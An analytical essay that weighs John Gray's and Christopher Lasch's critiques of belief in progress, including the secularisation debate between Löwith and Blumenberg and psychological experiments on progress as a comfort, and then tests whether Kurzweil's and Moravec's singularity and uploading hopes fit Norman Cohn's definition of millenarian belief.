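# The critique of progress as a myth, applied to hopes and fears about AGI

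## John Gray's case that belief in progress is a secular faith

The idea of progress is the belief that the human condition as a whole, and not only human knowledge, improves over time and can go on improving. It spread through Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and has had critics for about as long. Two well-known recent critics are the English political philosopher John Gray and the American historian Christopher Lasch. Their criticism bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, because many hopes and fears about AGI resemble much older stories. Some people expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and expect superintelligence to end disease, poverty and perhaps death. Others expect it to kill everyone. An eschatology is a religious teaching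 about how history ends and who finds salvation. Apocalyptic belief is the expectation that a single upheaval will soon end the present order of the world. Gray holds the secularisation thesis, which claims that modern ideas such as progress are religious ideas in non-religious form. If he is right, some apparent forecasts about AGI may be inherited religious beliefs, though an inherited belief can still be true.

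Gray made his case in the books *Straw Dogs* (2002) and *Black Mass* (2007) and in the essay *An illusion with a future*. He makes two arguments. The first is that knowledge grows over the course of history but civilisation doesn't. The second is about why people believe otherwise and where they got the belief. Gray tends not to separate the two, so a reader can easily conclude that the belief's religious origins prove it false.

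### Why knowledge accumulates and civilisation does not

Gray thinks the advance of science is real and cumulative, and that only an unrealistically large catastrophe could stop it. He dismisses the idea that science is just one belief system among others. He cites human power as proof. More people are alive than ever, and they are changing the climate and driving other species to extinction.

Gray also rejects moral relativism. In *An illusion with a future*, he writes that some ways of life are bad for everyone and that some periods of history are better than others. But things that are good for everyone conflict with each other, as justice does with mercy and equality with excellence. Freedom from arbitrary power and the avoidance of anarchy are both great goods, but people can't always have both in full. Gray thinks these conflicts come from human needs that don't change, so no discovery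 will resolve them. He sees ethics and politics as practical skills for coping with them. Such skills are harder to pass on than a theorem, so each generation has to learn them afresh and may fail.

Gray's denial of lasting improvement depends more on his claim that it is hard to teach people to handle conflicts of values than on his claim that those conflicts are permanent. Permanent conflict rules out a perfect society but not a better one, since two societies can face the same conflicts and one can handle them worse on every count. To rule out lasting improvement, Gray's argument also requires that people cannot accumulate what they learn about living together in laws, courts and schools, as they accumulate knowledge of chemistry. His evidence is mostly the twentieth century, when the growth of knowledge accelerated while political life got worse. He doesn't explain why institutions couldn't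 preserve at least some political learning, as libraries preserve scientific knowledge.

Gray concludes that, because knowledge grows while human needs stay the same, science gives people more power to do whatever they already wanted to do. In passages from *Straw Dogs* reproduced in Farnam Street's *John Gray*, he observes that pogroms are as old as Christendom but that the Holocaust needed railways, the telegraph and poison gas. The same growth of knowledge also lengthened lives and raised living standards, and the knowledge itself does not determine which way people use it.

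Gray does not deny that life can improve. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, he says the error is to imagine that improvement "can ever be cumulative". In an interview for Times Higher Education's *'History goes on; human beings don't change very much'*, he described the believer in progress as someone who expects human affairs to show the same "cumulative and all-but-irreversible advance" as knowledge. On the view he rejects, a society that abolishes slavery cannot slip back, and it goes on to win democracy.

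### Anaesthesia and torture

Anaesthesia and torture help show how much of this argument holds up. In *Be careful what you wish for*, a review of a later book by Gray, Hensher (2013) says that certainly no one would seriously wish to have lived before the discovery of anaesthesia. Gray's own favourite example is torture. In *A Modest Proposal*, a satire for the New Statesman, Gray (2003) pretended to admire Alan Dershowitz, the Harvard lawyer who had opened an American debate about torture, as a pioneer of liberal values. Later, talking to VICE about Guantanamo Bay and Abu Ghraib, he said that the earlier advances had been genuine and "were lost in an instant".

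Anaesthesia and the ban on torture illustrate the difference Gray has in mind. Trainee anaesthetists get from textbooks and machines what earlier doctors had to discover by trial, and nobody benefits from giving that knowledge up. A ban on torture lacks these protections. When a government is frightened, security conflicts with freedom from cruelty, and the people deciding whether to keep the ban may never have seen the cruelty it was meant to prevent.

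But painless surgery is also an improvement in how people live. It has lasted, and surgeons have built on it. So at least some improvements in human life do accumulate along with science, and Gray's statement that knowledge "merely increases human power" is wrong as written. He can still make the narrower claim that knowledge improves life where people's aims agree but gives both sides more power where their aims conflict.

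The case of torture is also less clear-cut than it looks. Malik (2013), in *From the vaults dissecting John Gray's Anatomy*, summarises Gray's evidence that American officials write memos to justify torture nearly a century after it was outlawed, and that millions of people remain enslaved long after abolition. The memos show that the ban can fail, but an official who needs a memo is working around a prohibition that still has some force. Deciding whether the world is back where it was before the bans requires some way of comparing the two states.

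### Adding up gains and losses

Gray describes history as "recurring gain and loss". Malcolm Bull argues in the London Review of Books that this is a strong claim. Kant observed that the human race must be improving, declining or standing still, and Gray's view commits him to the third. It requires gains and losses to cancel exactly, which is improbable on its face, and nobody could know that they do without adding them up, which Gray says is impossible. Bull adds that most people are trying to make things better, at least for themselves, so it would take strong evidence to show that their efforts achieve nothing overall. He also argues that constant decline should have made humans extinct by now.

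Gains can be fragile and still accumulate. In a toy model, a society gains an amount *g* in a good generation and loses an amount *l* in a bad one, and a share *p* of generations are good. The average change per generation is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. Any gain can vanish in the next generation, just as Gray says, but if two generations in three are good and gains and losses are the same size, the society gains an average of *g*/3 per generation.

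Gray could answer that *g* and *l* have no common scale. If people cannot trade liberty against order at any fixed rate, then the sum has no result, and it is a mistake to ask whether humanity is up or down. That would suit his view of values and his claim that humanity is not a single agent that could advance or retreat. But he would have to give up his flat verdict, because if history has no total, "no progress" is as unfounded as "progress". Bull also has a reply. The difficulty of adding up every benefit for everybody doesn't mean that nobody can add up some benefits for some people, and he mentions the existing indices of human rights and wellbeing as flawed but not worthless. Once one accepts such limited sums, claims about progress become ordinary empirical claims, true of some things in some places.

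Bull also thinks that some social gains last. His example is the convention that all motorists drive on the same side of the road, which restricts freedom a little and benefits everyone. Such conventions often survive for as long as the problem they solve. This refutes the claim that nothing outside science endures, but it is a weaker reply to the case of torture. Drivers have little reason to break the rule when everyone else follows it, so it largely enforces itself. A ban on torture has to restrain people who believe, sometimes sincerely, that breaking it would save lives. Gray's pessimism is most plausible for rules of this kind.

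The critic Terry Eagleton had a different complaint when he reviewed *Straw Dogs* for the Guardian in 2002. He wrote that Gray spends 150 pages mocking the idea of progress and only then admits that anaesthetics have their merits. He also called Gray's opponent a straw man, describing him as a starry-eyed rationalist who died out with John Stuart Mill.

The charge has some merit, because Gray's statements of the belief he attacks vary in strength. In 2007 he told The Vienna Review, for its *Political Myths*, that the myth is the idea that what one generation achieves in ethics and politics "cannot be lost". Hardly anyone who has read about the 1930s believes that. In *An illusion with a future* he concedes that no one thinks progress is inevitable, and criticises those who think it is possible. He names Popper, Hayek, Habermas and Fukuyama, all post-Victorian thinkers, as preachers of the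 faith that science can help to create a better world than any in history. That is a fair answer to Eagleton, since such people plainly exist. But pointing out that gains can be lost does little to refute them, because they already agree.

Gray considers whether to keep a more modest belief in progress, and grants that hope for a better future may have helped to end slavery. He once tried to sketch a vision of progress that respected the limits of the Earth. He came to doubt that any such vision could prevail when people feel that vital necessities are under threat, since they will try to secure them at once, even by going to war, and he thinks belief in progress hides this from them. He tells readers who find life without the hope of progress unbearable that most people who ever lived had no such hope, and that a great many of them were happy. He doesn't expect to convert anyone, and thinks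 modern people cannot give up the illusion by an act of will.

### A Christian shape for history

Gray's account of why people believe in progress starts from Freud, who argued in 1927 that religion is an illusion. Freud used the word for a belief that people hold because it consoles them, whether or not it is true. Gray thinks belief in progress also consoles people, by assuring them that history is going somewhere, as belief in divine providence once did.

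In Gray's account, most cultures never felt they needed such an assurance. Aristotle thought history involved growth and decline, as in plants and animals. Hume expected civilisation and barbarism to alternate for ever. Hindus and Buddhists seek liberation from time, so a good ending to history would be no use to them. Christianity made salvation a historical event, within a story that begins with a rebellion against God and ends with the Last Judgment, and Saint Paul extended that story to all of humanity. In early nineteenth-century France, Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte combined this expectation of salvation with the success of science. They thought that ethics and politics would become sciences and that war and poverty would end. They also devised a Religion of Humanity, with a priesthood and a costume that buttoned up the back so that nobody could dress without help. Gray emphasises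 their influence on Mill, Marx and Herbert Spencer, who all absorbed their hopes.

*Black Mass* extends the argument to revolutionary politics. The Jacobins and the Bolsheviks expected a sudden break that would end the old evils, and Gray takes this to be the End-Time of the early Christians, with human beings doing God's part. For the medieval link, he relies on the historian Norman Cohn, who studied millenarian sects that awaited a collective salvation on earth. More surprisingly, Gray groups liberal reformers with the revolutionaries. He writes that belief in an imminent end and belief in gradual improvement are at bottom "not so different", since both are myths that answer a need for meaning. This is hard to accept, because reformers usually don't expect a final state of society as revolutionaries do, and someone who campaigns for cleaner water doesn't need a view about where history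 is heading.

Even if Gray is right about the ancestry of the belief in progress, that doesn't show whether things are getting better. According to Bull, *Black Mass* commits the genetic fallacy of judging a belief false because of its origin. Gray claims that the idea of progress began in apocalyptic religion and that every theory of progress is ill-founded, and he lets the reader suppose that the first claim establishes the second. Bull notes that scholars routinely use concepts with religious precursors, such as sovereignty and canon, without thinking the worse of them. Gray is more careful in the essay, where he borrows Freud's definition and so leaves room for a comforting belief to be true. An origin in faith can still matter in a smaller way. If people would hold a belief whatever the evidence, its popularity is no evidence for it, and one has to look at the record.

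### Löwith and Blumenberg

Whether belief in progress descends from Christianity was disputed before Gray wrote his books. The German philosopher Karl Löwith gave the classic statement of the secularisation thesis in *Meaning in History* (1949). He argued that the ancients saw history as a cycle, like the seasons, and that Judaism and Christianity introduced a single history with a goal. In his account, modern philosophers from Voltaire to Marx kept the goal but dropped God. He wrote that the modern mind sees dimly because it sees with one eye of faith and one of reason. Lasch rejects the descent from Christianity altogether and traces the belief to a new approval of limitless desire.

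Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, attacked this view in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, published in 1966 and later translated into English (Blumenberg, 1983). He objects that the Last Judgment breaks into history from outside, whereas progress grows out of what people are already doing. For most of the Christian era, believers also feared the last things more than they hoped for them, and such fear discourages people from building for the future. He adds that the idea of progress doesn't need a religious origin because it has other origins. Seventeenth-century scientists stopped treating Aristotle as a fixed authority and began to think of knowledge as a long cooperative task under a common method. Astronomy was the model case because some observations take centuries, so later astronomers know more simply because time has passed. Writers and artists of the period also stopped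 regarding the works of antiquity as permanent models of perfection.

Blumenberg explains why so many philosophers went on to describe progress as a law governing all of history by distinguishing three things that may happen when a religious culture turns secular. First, an idea may pass over with its content intact. He allowed that Rousseau's *Confessions* did this by turning divine judgement into literary self-judgement. Second, a question may outlast its answer. Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole means, and thinkers who no longer accepted the Christian answer still felt obliged to give one. They therefore stretched the modest idea that methodical work can improve things to cover all of history, past and future. Blumenberg calls this replacement of an old answer with a new one "reoccupation". Third, people may keep using religious words because they have no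 better ones. Bull complains that Gray blurs these three cases and treats George W. Bush's phrase "axis of evil" as if it had real theological content.

Löwith answered Blumenberg in a 1968 review, which Torbidoni (2020) translates and defends in *Secularization, a valid category*. Löwith says it is no objection that Christians waited for an act of God while moderns wait for the results of human effort, since to "secularise" an expectation just means to move it from the next world into this one. He had argued that biblical prophecy and Christian eschatology opened a "horizon" of future fulfilment, without which the modern faith in progress would not have been possible. He had never claimed that the modern world is a Christian heresy. Torbidoni thinks that Blumenberg was attacking a straw man, and that Löwith could accept both the Christian background and the independent contribution of science.

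Löwith may well be right on those terms, but that does little to help Gray, because a horizon is much less than a creed. Even if Christianity taught Europeans to look to the future for fulfilment, they might still have found good reasons to expect some things to improve. And if Blumenberg is right, the belief that progress is possible arose respectably from the practice of science, while the belief that it is inevitable is an overreach. Gray's critique works best against the belief in inevitability, but he himself says that nobody holds that belief any more.

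### Progress as a comfort

The psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens and his colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested Gray's claim that people cling to progress because it consoles them. According to Pacific Standard's *Fearing Death?*, 33 women in the first experiment of *Things will get better* (2009) wrote about either their own death or dental pain, then read an essay that called human progress an illusion. Those who had written about death agreed with the essay less.

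The team next studied loss of control instead of death, in experiments that Rutjens (2012) describes in *Start making sense*. The researchers asked 43 participants, 36 of whom completed the forms, to recall an event over which they had or lacked control, and then showed them a short essay based on Gray's ideas. Participants who had recalled a lack of control rated its author 4.42 on a nine-point scale, against 5.63 for the others. To test whether they might simply have disliked criticism of any kind, a follow-up with 155 people gave half of them an attack on the Dutch railways instead. Thinking about an uncontrollable future lowered the ratings of the anti-progress author (4.06 against 5.01) but made almost no difference to the ratings of the railway critic (4.61 against 4.71). The researchers also questioned 25 students on a flight and 18 on a campus. The passengers felt less in control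 and believed more in progress (4.13 against 3.41 on a seven-point scale), though the students had not been randomly assigned to the two settings.

A later experiment, with a representative sample of 276 Dutch people, comes closer to Gray's idea that belief in progress is a substitute for religion. Rutjens reports that thoughts of death raised belief in moral progress among the less religious and had no significant effect among the more religious. Belief in technological progress didn't change in either group.

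These results fit Gray's argument, but other psychologists have since had trouble with the theories behind them. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2018) reports a repeat, with 829 people, of the experiment that had inspired the work on control. Threatening people's sense of personal control did not raise their belief in a controlling God. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, report that 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants could not reproduce the finding that thoughts of death make people defend their worldview. A more recent *Registered Replication Report*, with 3,447 participants in 11 countries, confirmed that experimenters can prompt thoughts of death, but what people then do in response remains unclear. None of these teams retested belief in progress itself, so the Amsterdam results are unrefuted, but they come from mostly small samples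 and the evidence for related effects is shaky. Even solid results would not settle whether the belief is true, since a belief can be both comforting and correct.

Some of Rutjens's data fits poorly with Gray's description of faith in moral progress as the ruling creed of secular modern people. In the last of the control experiments, 43 Dutch participants drew lines to show how they expected morality and society to develop, on graphs where a line could rise by about 18 millimetres. Those who had recalled a lack of control drew a rise of 7.55 millimetres by 2020. Those who had just recalled an unpleasant event that they could control showed barely any faith in moral progress, drawing a rise of only 0.67 millimetres by 2020 and 1.10 by 2100.

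## Christopher Lasch's case against limitless improvement

The finding that Dutch participants expected hardly any moral progress is less of a problem for Lasch's argument than for Gray's. In *The True and Only Heaven* (1991), Lasch argues that faith in human perfectibility did not survive the First World War, but that people still assume their desires will keep growing and their standard of living will keep rising to match. Jolley (1991), in *Getting Better All the Time?*, quotes his definition of progress as "the promise of steady improvement with no foreseeable ending at all". Someone can believe in that promise without expecting a perfect society. Lasch thinks the political left and right both believe in it. In *The Obsolescence of Left & Right* (1989), an article he adapted from the then-unfinished book, he writes that the American right's deference to traditional values cannot hide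 its commitment to unlimited growth.

Lasch starts the book by asking why serious people go on believing in progress despite "massive evidence" against it. In *The True and Only Lasch* (Modern Age, 2016), Susan McWilliams lists what he has in mind, including the atrocities of the twentieth century, a collapsing middle class and a deteriorating climate. He doesn't weigh these against gains such as longer lives or painless surgery. Vachon (2019) points out in *Christopher Lasch* that Lasch is writing the history of an idea and does not try to refute the improvement in living conditions point by point. So the book can't settle whether life has improved, and a reader who thinks it has will find the opening question loaded. Lasch's contribution is an account of why the belief is so hard to shake and an argument that endless growth is neither possible nor good for people.

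### How insatiable desire became respectable

Lasch argues that before the eighteenth century, Europeans assumed that societies decay. Christians thought that providence governed history, while republican thinkers in the line of Machiavelli wrote of fortune. Neither group imagined that people could build a social order that would not decay. Grace helped Christians live with that knowledge without despair, as virtue did for republican citizens. Republicans attributed the decay to growing wealth, which leads citizens to specialise, pay professional soldiers to fight for them and come to prefer private comfort to public duty.

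Bernard Mandeville, David Hume and above all Adam Smith drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They agreed that commerce multiplies people's wants, but thought that growing wants create employment and raise productivity. A family that wants better shoes gives work to a shoemaker, who can then afford a better coat. Smith relied on this kind of everyday spending more than on the luxuries of the rich. According to Lasch, the decisive break came when writers began to treat human needs as historical rather than natural. A natural need such as hunger can be satisfied, but if each new comfort creates a new need, production has to expand for ever to keep up. Such a society has no obvious point at which it must decline. Lasch concludes that Smith's approval of appetite exempted modern society, "in effect, from the judgment of time".

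The last step is the weakest, because growth might stop even if it doesn't corrupt citizens. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith himself describes a country that has become as rich as its soil, climate and situation allow. Lasch uses the words "in effect" to signal that he is stating what he takes Smith's economics to imply. He also credits Smith with serious doubts. Smith thought that the division of labour dulled workers' minds, and he admired the self-command that people learn in war and politics more than the gentler virtues of commerce. Lasch says that later critics of specialisation have added little to Smith's indictment.

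### Lasch against the Christian origin

Gray gives Auguste Comte a leading part in the story of progress, but Lasch puts him among the "second-rate thinkers" whose speculations about a perfect future contributed little to a plausible theory. Lasch also rejects the claim that the idea of progress came from Christianity. Vachon reports that he spends much of his first chapter criticising historians who trace it to the Christian view of time as linear. Lasch writes that "Christians and pagans alike" believed the judgment of time hung like a sword over everything people made. Augustine is the kind of Christian he has in mind, and the RealClearReligion column *Progressivism, Punk Rock & Christopher Lasch* (2011) quotes Augustine asking, after Rome fell, what it matters who rules a man who must soon die, provided the rulers don't force him to do wrong.

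This is good evidence that orthodox Christians did not expect earthly states to improve for ever. It doesn't refute Löwith, who claimed only that Christianity taught Europeans to look ahead to a fulfilment. Someone can await the Last Judgment and still expect every empire to fall before it comes. The medieval sects that expected salvation on earth also did not share Augustine's view. Lasch's stronger point is that belief in endless improvement doesn't require a last day, so a historian can explain it without any doctrine about the end of the world.

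| | Gray | Lasch |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the belief | The Christian hope of salvation within history, later joined to the prestige of science | The eighteenth-century approval of insatiable desire as the motor of production |
| Main error | Thinking that gains in ethics and politics accumulate as knowledge does | Thinking that wants and production can expand without limit and that modern society will escape decay |
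| What should replace it | Practical skill in coping with conflicts that never end, without the consolation of progress | Hope, a sense of limits, and work that makes people independent |

Lasch's history doesn't refute the belief in progress any more than Gray's does. Even if Smith approved of greed, that doesn't show that growth will stop. To show that, Lasch needs separate evidence about natural resources or what people want.

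### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour work week helps to test Lasch's view of desire. In "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" (1930), Keynes predicted that machines would one day meet people's material needs, so that they would need to work only three hours a day and could turn to living well. The forecast assumes that people will at some point have enough, but if Lasch is right about modern economies, the amount they consider enough keeps rising.

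Skidelsky reports in *The Machine Age* that average real income per head in rich countries has risen about fivefold since 1930, from $5,000 to $25,000 in 1990 dollars, roughly as Keynes expected. The full-time working week has fallen only from about 50 hours to 40. If the share of people in work had stayed the same, output per hour would have risen by a factor of 5 × 50/40 = 6.25. A worker could then earn the average income of 1930 in 50/6.25 = 8 hours a week. The 15-hour week Keynes forecast would bring in 15 × 6.25/50 = 1.875 times that income, or about $9,400. Instead, people in rich countries work 40 hours a week for five times the income of 1930, much as Lasch would predict.

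But the figures don't prove that desire is insatiable. Keynes expected both the fivefold income and the short week, which would have required output per hour to rise almost seventeenfold, so part of his mistake was about productivity. Wants might still level off at incomes that rich countries have only recently reached. Skidelsky, however, blames insatiable wants, which he thinks are partly natural and partly created by people with something to sell. He adds that Keynes treated work purely as a burden, although it also gives life meaning, and assumed everyone would share the gains. Many people work longer than they want to just to keep what they have, for example by taking a second job to pay the rent, and their long hours aren't evidence of limitless desire.

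Keynes, one of Lasch's leading progressives, is also an awkward case for him because he expected progress to reach an end point. Lasch places Keynes in Smith's tradition because he attacked thrift and wanted governments to keep consumption up. But Keynes's forecast describes a destination, and he later counted himself and his Cambridge friends among "the last of the Utopians".

Lasch would have objected even if the fifteen-hour week had come. He thought people learn responsibility and self-reliance by producing things, so a life of consuming what machines make would be poorer, however pleasant. This objection doesn't depend on whether wants are insatiable, and it applies equally to AI companies' promises of abundance.

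### Optimism, hope and nostalgia

Lasch uses "optimism" to mean the expectation that things will get better, and in particular that an economy can keep satisfying an ever-growing range of wants. Hope, in his sense, "trusts life without denying its tragic character". A hopeful person can expect defeat and still think that justice is worth pursuing. Watts (1992), in *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Critic*, explains that optimism easily turns into despair when events go badly, whereas hopeful people never assumed that events would go well.

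The RealClearReligion columnist defines hope as faith that truth and justice will win in the end, even if the United States falls, which is closer to a forecast than Lasch's own wording. Jolley, a pastor, thinks Lasch offers too little, because Christians place their hope in God's providence while Lasch asks readers to trust life itself. Jolley has a point, since several of the people Lasch admires for their hope, such as the theologian Jonathan Edwards and Martin Luther King, had religious grounds for it. A reader who doesn't share their faith can admire their hope without finding a reason to adopt it.

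Lasch calls nostalgia the "ideological twin" of progress. As the New York Review of Books critic explains, nostalgic people see the past as lovely and irrecoverable, so they agree with believers in progress that change was inevitable. Lasch prefers memory, by which he means treating the past as continuous with the present and still useful to it. He can use this distinction to answer the charge of nostalgia, but the defence works only if people today could make some use of the past he describes.

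### Who lives within limits?

Lasch finds his alternative among artisans, farmers, tradesmen and small proprietors, mostly in nineteenth-century America. He credits them with a "sense of limits", the understanding that every gain brings some loss. He says they learnt this from experience, because "improvement" harmed them more often than it helped. A shoemaker with his own shop could lose both his trade and his independence to a factory, even as shoes got cheaper. They wanted enough property to be independent, and they asked whether a person who works for wages can be free. Lasch says that by the twentieth century hardly anyone asked that question, and reformers looked for substitutes, such as a fairer distribution of income or a bigger share in consumption. He calls the older outlook populism, a word he applies to much more than the farmers' movement of the 1890s.

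Yeselson (2009), in *Avoiding the Lasch of Modernity*, objects that Lasch's history of workers stops too early. In the 1930s millions of unskilled Americans of many ethnic backgrounds, who owned neither their tools nor their shops, built the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions that helped create a large middle class. According to Yeselson, radio, films and advertising, with their promise of abundance for all, helped unite workers from communities that had distrusted each other. Lasch could reply that these unions won better pay by giving up control over the work, and he does say that industrial unionism posed no challenge to scientific management. That describes the bargain fairly, but many workers had good reasons to accept it, and in this case the desire for more brought them together to act as citizens.

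Jean Bethke Elshtain, a sympathetic reviewer, complains in First Things' *A Modern Jeremiad* that Lasch says something can be saved from the wreckage but never really shows how or where. He speaks of alternatives, then takes apart the language people have for them, including the word "community". Lasch concedes much of this. He writes that populism asks the right questions but has no "ready-made set of answers", and that its modern heirs don't explain how small-scale production could work in a modern economy. He can fairly reply that a critic may identify a mistake without having a programme to correct it. This reply helps him less when he recommends the sense of limits as a way to live, because small property made that way of life possible.

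The New York Review critic defends liberals by pointing out that they count the recognition of individual rights as progress. Lasch's account of desire leaves this out, and he hardly mentions rights at all. He praises the civil rights movement in the American South for its moral discipline and suggests that it won over lower-middle-class whites. The critic answers that in Montgomery, Alabama, where black residents boycotted segregated buses in 1955, the whites who played a notable part opposed and harassed the boycotters. The boycott succeeded because the Supreme Court ruled for the protesters on the same day that a local judge issued an order that would have broken it. The critic grants that religious faith made the protest possible, so Lasch is right about the source of the boycotters' endurance. But they also needed a principle that overrode the local loyalties Lasch wants liberals to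 respect.

A sense of limits is easier to recommend to people who already have enough. For a poor family or a poor country, it can amount to advice to stay poor. Lasch answers that the rich have to accept limits first. The Frailest Thing's *The Economy of Desire and the Failure of Politics* (2011) quotes a passage in which he calls the defence of the West's "riotous standard of living" self-defeating, because it will damage the environment for everyone and widen the gap between rich and poor nations. He doubted that the planet could support a middle-class American life for all. He did not defend inequality, and a writer for Front Porch Republic notes that he called for a "huge jobs program" in 1994.

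Lasch's prediction about the gap between rich and poor countries has held up badly for at least China, which was poor in 1991 and then grew much faster than the rich countries for three decades. That growth came from the industrial expansion Lasch distrusted, and it caused heavy pollution. His ecological worry therefore holds up better than his claim about poor nations. If the planet cannot support rich-world consumption for everyone, fairness requires the rich to consume less, but Lasch doesn't explain how a democracy would get them to agree.

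## Promises of AGI and transhumanism as millenarian belief

Lasch wanted the rich to accept limits, whereas transhumanists want technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Many of them also expect AI to produce enough for everyone. Critics often call these hopes millenarian. We can check that charge against a definition by Norman Cohn, the historian of medieval sects on whom Gray relies. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, Cohn gave five marks of the salvation that millenarian sects expected: it is collective, because the faithful enjoy it as a group; terrestrial, because it happens on this earth and not in heaven; imminent, meaning both soon and sudden; total, because it brings perfection and not just improvement; and miraculous, because supernatural agents bring it about or help to.

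Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, warns that any exact definition is partly a matter of choice. According to CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an encyclopaedia entry from a British research centre, some later scholars also apply the term to heavenly salvation and to secular cases, such as groups that expect extraterrestrials to change the world. Cohn's definition is stricter, so it is a better test of whether the promises of AGI and transhumanism are millenarian.

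### Kurzweil's singularity

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known believer in the singularity, a predicted point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast for people to foresee or follow. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) summarises the forecast that people will merge their minds with machines by 2050, live far longer and solve problems such as hunger and climate change.

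This future is terrestrial. Kurzweil expects "software-based humans" who live on the Web and project bodies when they want them. This sounds a little like heaven, but these humans would still depend on physical computers and electricity.

Cohn describes millenarian salvation as imminent in two senses, coming both soon and suddenly. The singularity Kurzweil predicts is imminent only in the first sense. He told Science Friday that he still expects AI to pass the Turing test, by conversing as a person would, in 2029, and the singularity to come in 2045. He bases these dates on the growth of computing power, which he says has followed a straight line on a logarithmic graph for 81 years. Such a line means that computing power multiplies by the same factor over any equal period, so no year marks a sudden break.

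Whether the promised change is total depends on how much Kurzweil promises about death, and he promises much more than improvement but somewhat less than perfection. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports his claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already be alive. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2030, the point at which it adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. That would defeat ageing, but people could still die in accidents. If everyone kept a constant one-in-1,000 chance of dying each year, roughly the risk of a young American adult, they would live another 1,000 years on average, but only 37 per cent would live that long. Kurzweil told Jefferson Public Radio (2025) that he doesn't guarantee immortality. His *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) also explains that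 "singularity" refers to the horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to infinity.

The collective mark is harder to apply. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that the salvation is "not collective but selective", because only people who can afford the technology will get it. Hughes likewise finds that most believers in the singularity expect to be among the lucky ones. But Cohn's sects were selective too, since they reserved salvation for the faithful. The difference is that Kurzweil doesn't make belief a condition, so someone who rejects his ideas could take the same cancer drug as someone who accepts them.

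### A mechanism in place of a miracle

The miraculous mark is the hardest to apply, because Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose ideas he popularised, describe how their future would come about. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain, starting with the retina, which sends the brain about a million signals ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each signal, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. Moravec estimates the whole brain does 10,000 times as much, or 10 trillion instructions per second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected supercomputers to reach that rate in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty.

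Graphics chips in ordinary computers passed 10 trillion operations per second in the 2010s, well ahead of Moravec's schedule. He expected the fastest progress to come from robotics and thought that neural networks worked best on simple tasks, such as the kind of learning slugs do, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks. He made an ordinary, fallible forecast that was right about hardware and wrong about software.

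He is just as specific about immortality. In his scenario, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to let the program take over from the tissue, and feels no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and goes deeper, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes up in a machine. Nobody can do this, but he describes a concrete procedure, and most of its steps could fail in ways people could detect.

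The claim that the patient survives is the exception. Pressing the button shows only that the program does what the tissue did. Moravec adds that the program could run on several machines at once, each a "thinking, feeling" version of the patient. Two copies with separate lives can't both be the same person, and if neither is the patient, the operation was fatal. Moravec could answer that memories and character need to continue, whether or not identity does. But he goes on to imagine people trading memories until they mostly remember other people's experiences, so a reader who wanted to live for ever may not survive in any recognisable form.

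Kurzweil's forecast also doesn't explain how greater intelligence would end hunger. Hunger depends on wars, prices and governments, and a graph of computing power doesn't cover any of them. Believers can reply that a superintelligence would work out the answer. Like the miracles in the sects' beliefs, this reply connects the present to the promised future without describing the steps, although it involves nothing supernatural.

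### Does transhumanism work like a religion?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their story from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe a pattern with four parts. Writers like Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and then die. They expect a glorious new world of computation. They also expect people to upload their minds to enter it and escape death. Moravec fits this pattern well. He dreads "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines", and dismisses even a genetically engineered superhuman as a second-rate robot.

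Much of the pattern also fits a patient waiting for a kidney transplant, who is unhappy with a failing body and looks forward to a better life in a repaired one. Moravec differs from this patient because he disdains biological bodies in general.

In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) separates two strands of transhumanism. One is the effort to enhance people now through drugs, gene therapy and treatments for ageing, which she calls straightforwardly secular. The other is the hope of immortality in computers, which she finds full of religious themes. She concludes that transhumanism functions as a religion, with its own texts, leaders and account of how history ends, though she grants that this depends on how one defines religion. Many political movements also have texts, leaders and a goal for history, so classifying transhumanism as a religion gives little indication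 of whether a particular treatment will work.

Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist whom Tirosh-Samuelson discusses, is willing to call the movement a religion, but he thinks it resembles other religions because transhumanists and religious believers share basic human desires. If he is right, transhumanists could have arrived at their hopes without inheriting anything from Christianity. Tirosh-Samuelson cites a comparison by Geraci that counts against this explanation. American roboticists have tended to avoid giving robots human form and to look for a way out of the body, whereas Japanese engineers, influenced by Buddhism and Shinto, celebrate the body. A universal fear of death wouldn't explain that difference, but local religion might, as might the markets that the two industries serve.

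James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, accepts much of the comparison. In *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), he notes that revolutionary socialism and fascism had the same millennial impulses without appealing to prophecy. He uses the history to identify likely mistakes, arguing that millennial thinking leads people to over- or underestimate catastrophic risks and to become fatalistic about reducing them. Knowing this, he argues, can help them judge better. This is a better use of the comparison than trying to refute a forecast by pointing to its millenarian origins. It gives readers reason to check Kurzweil's dates more carefully, without deciding in advance whether they are right.

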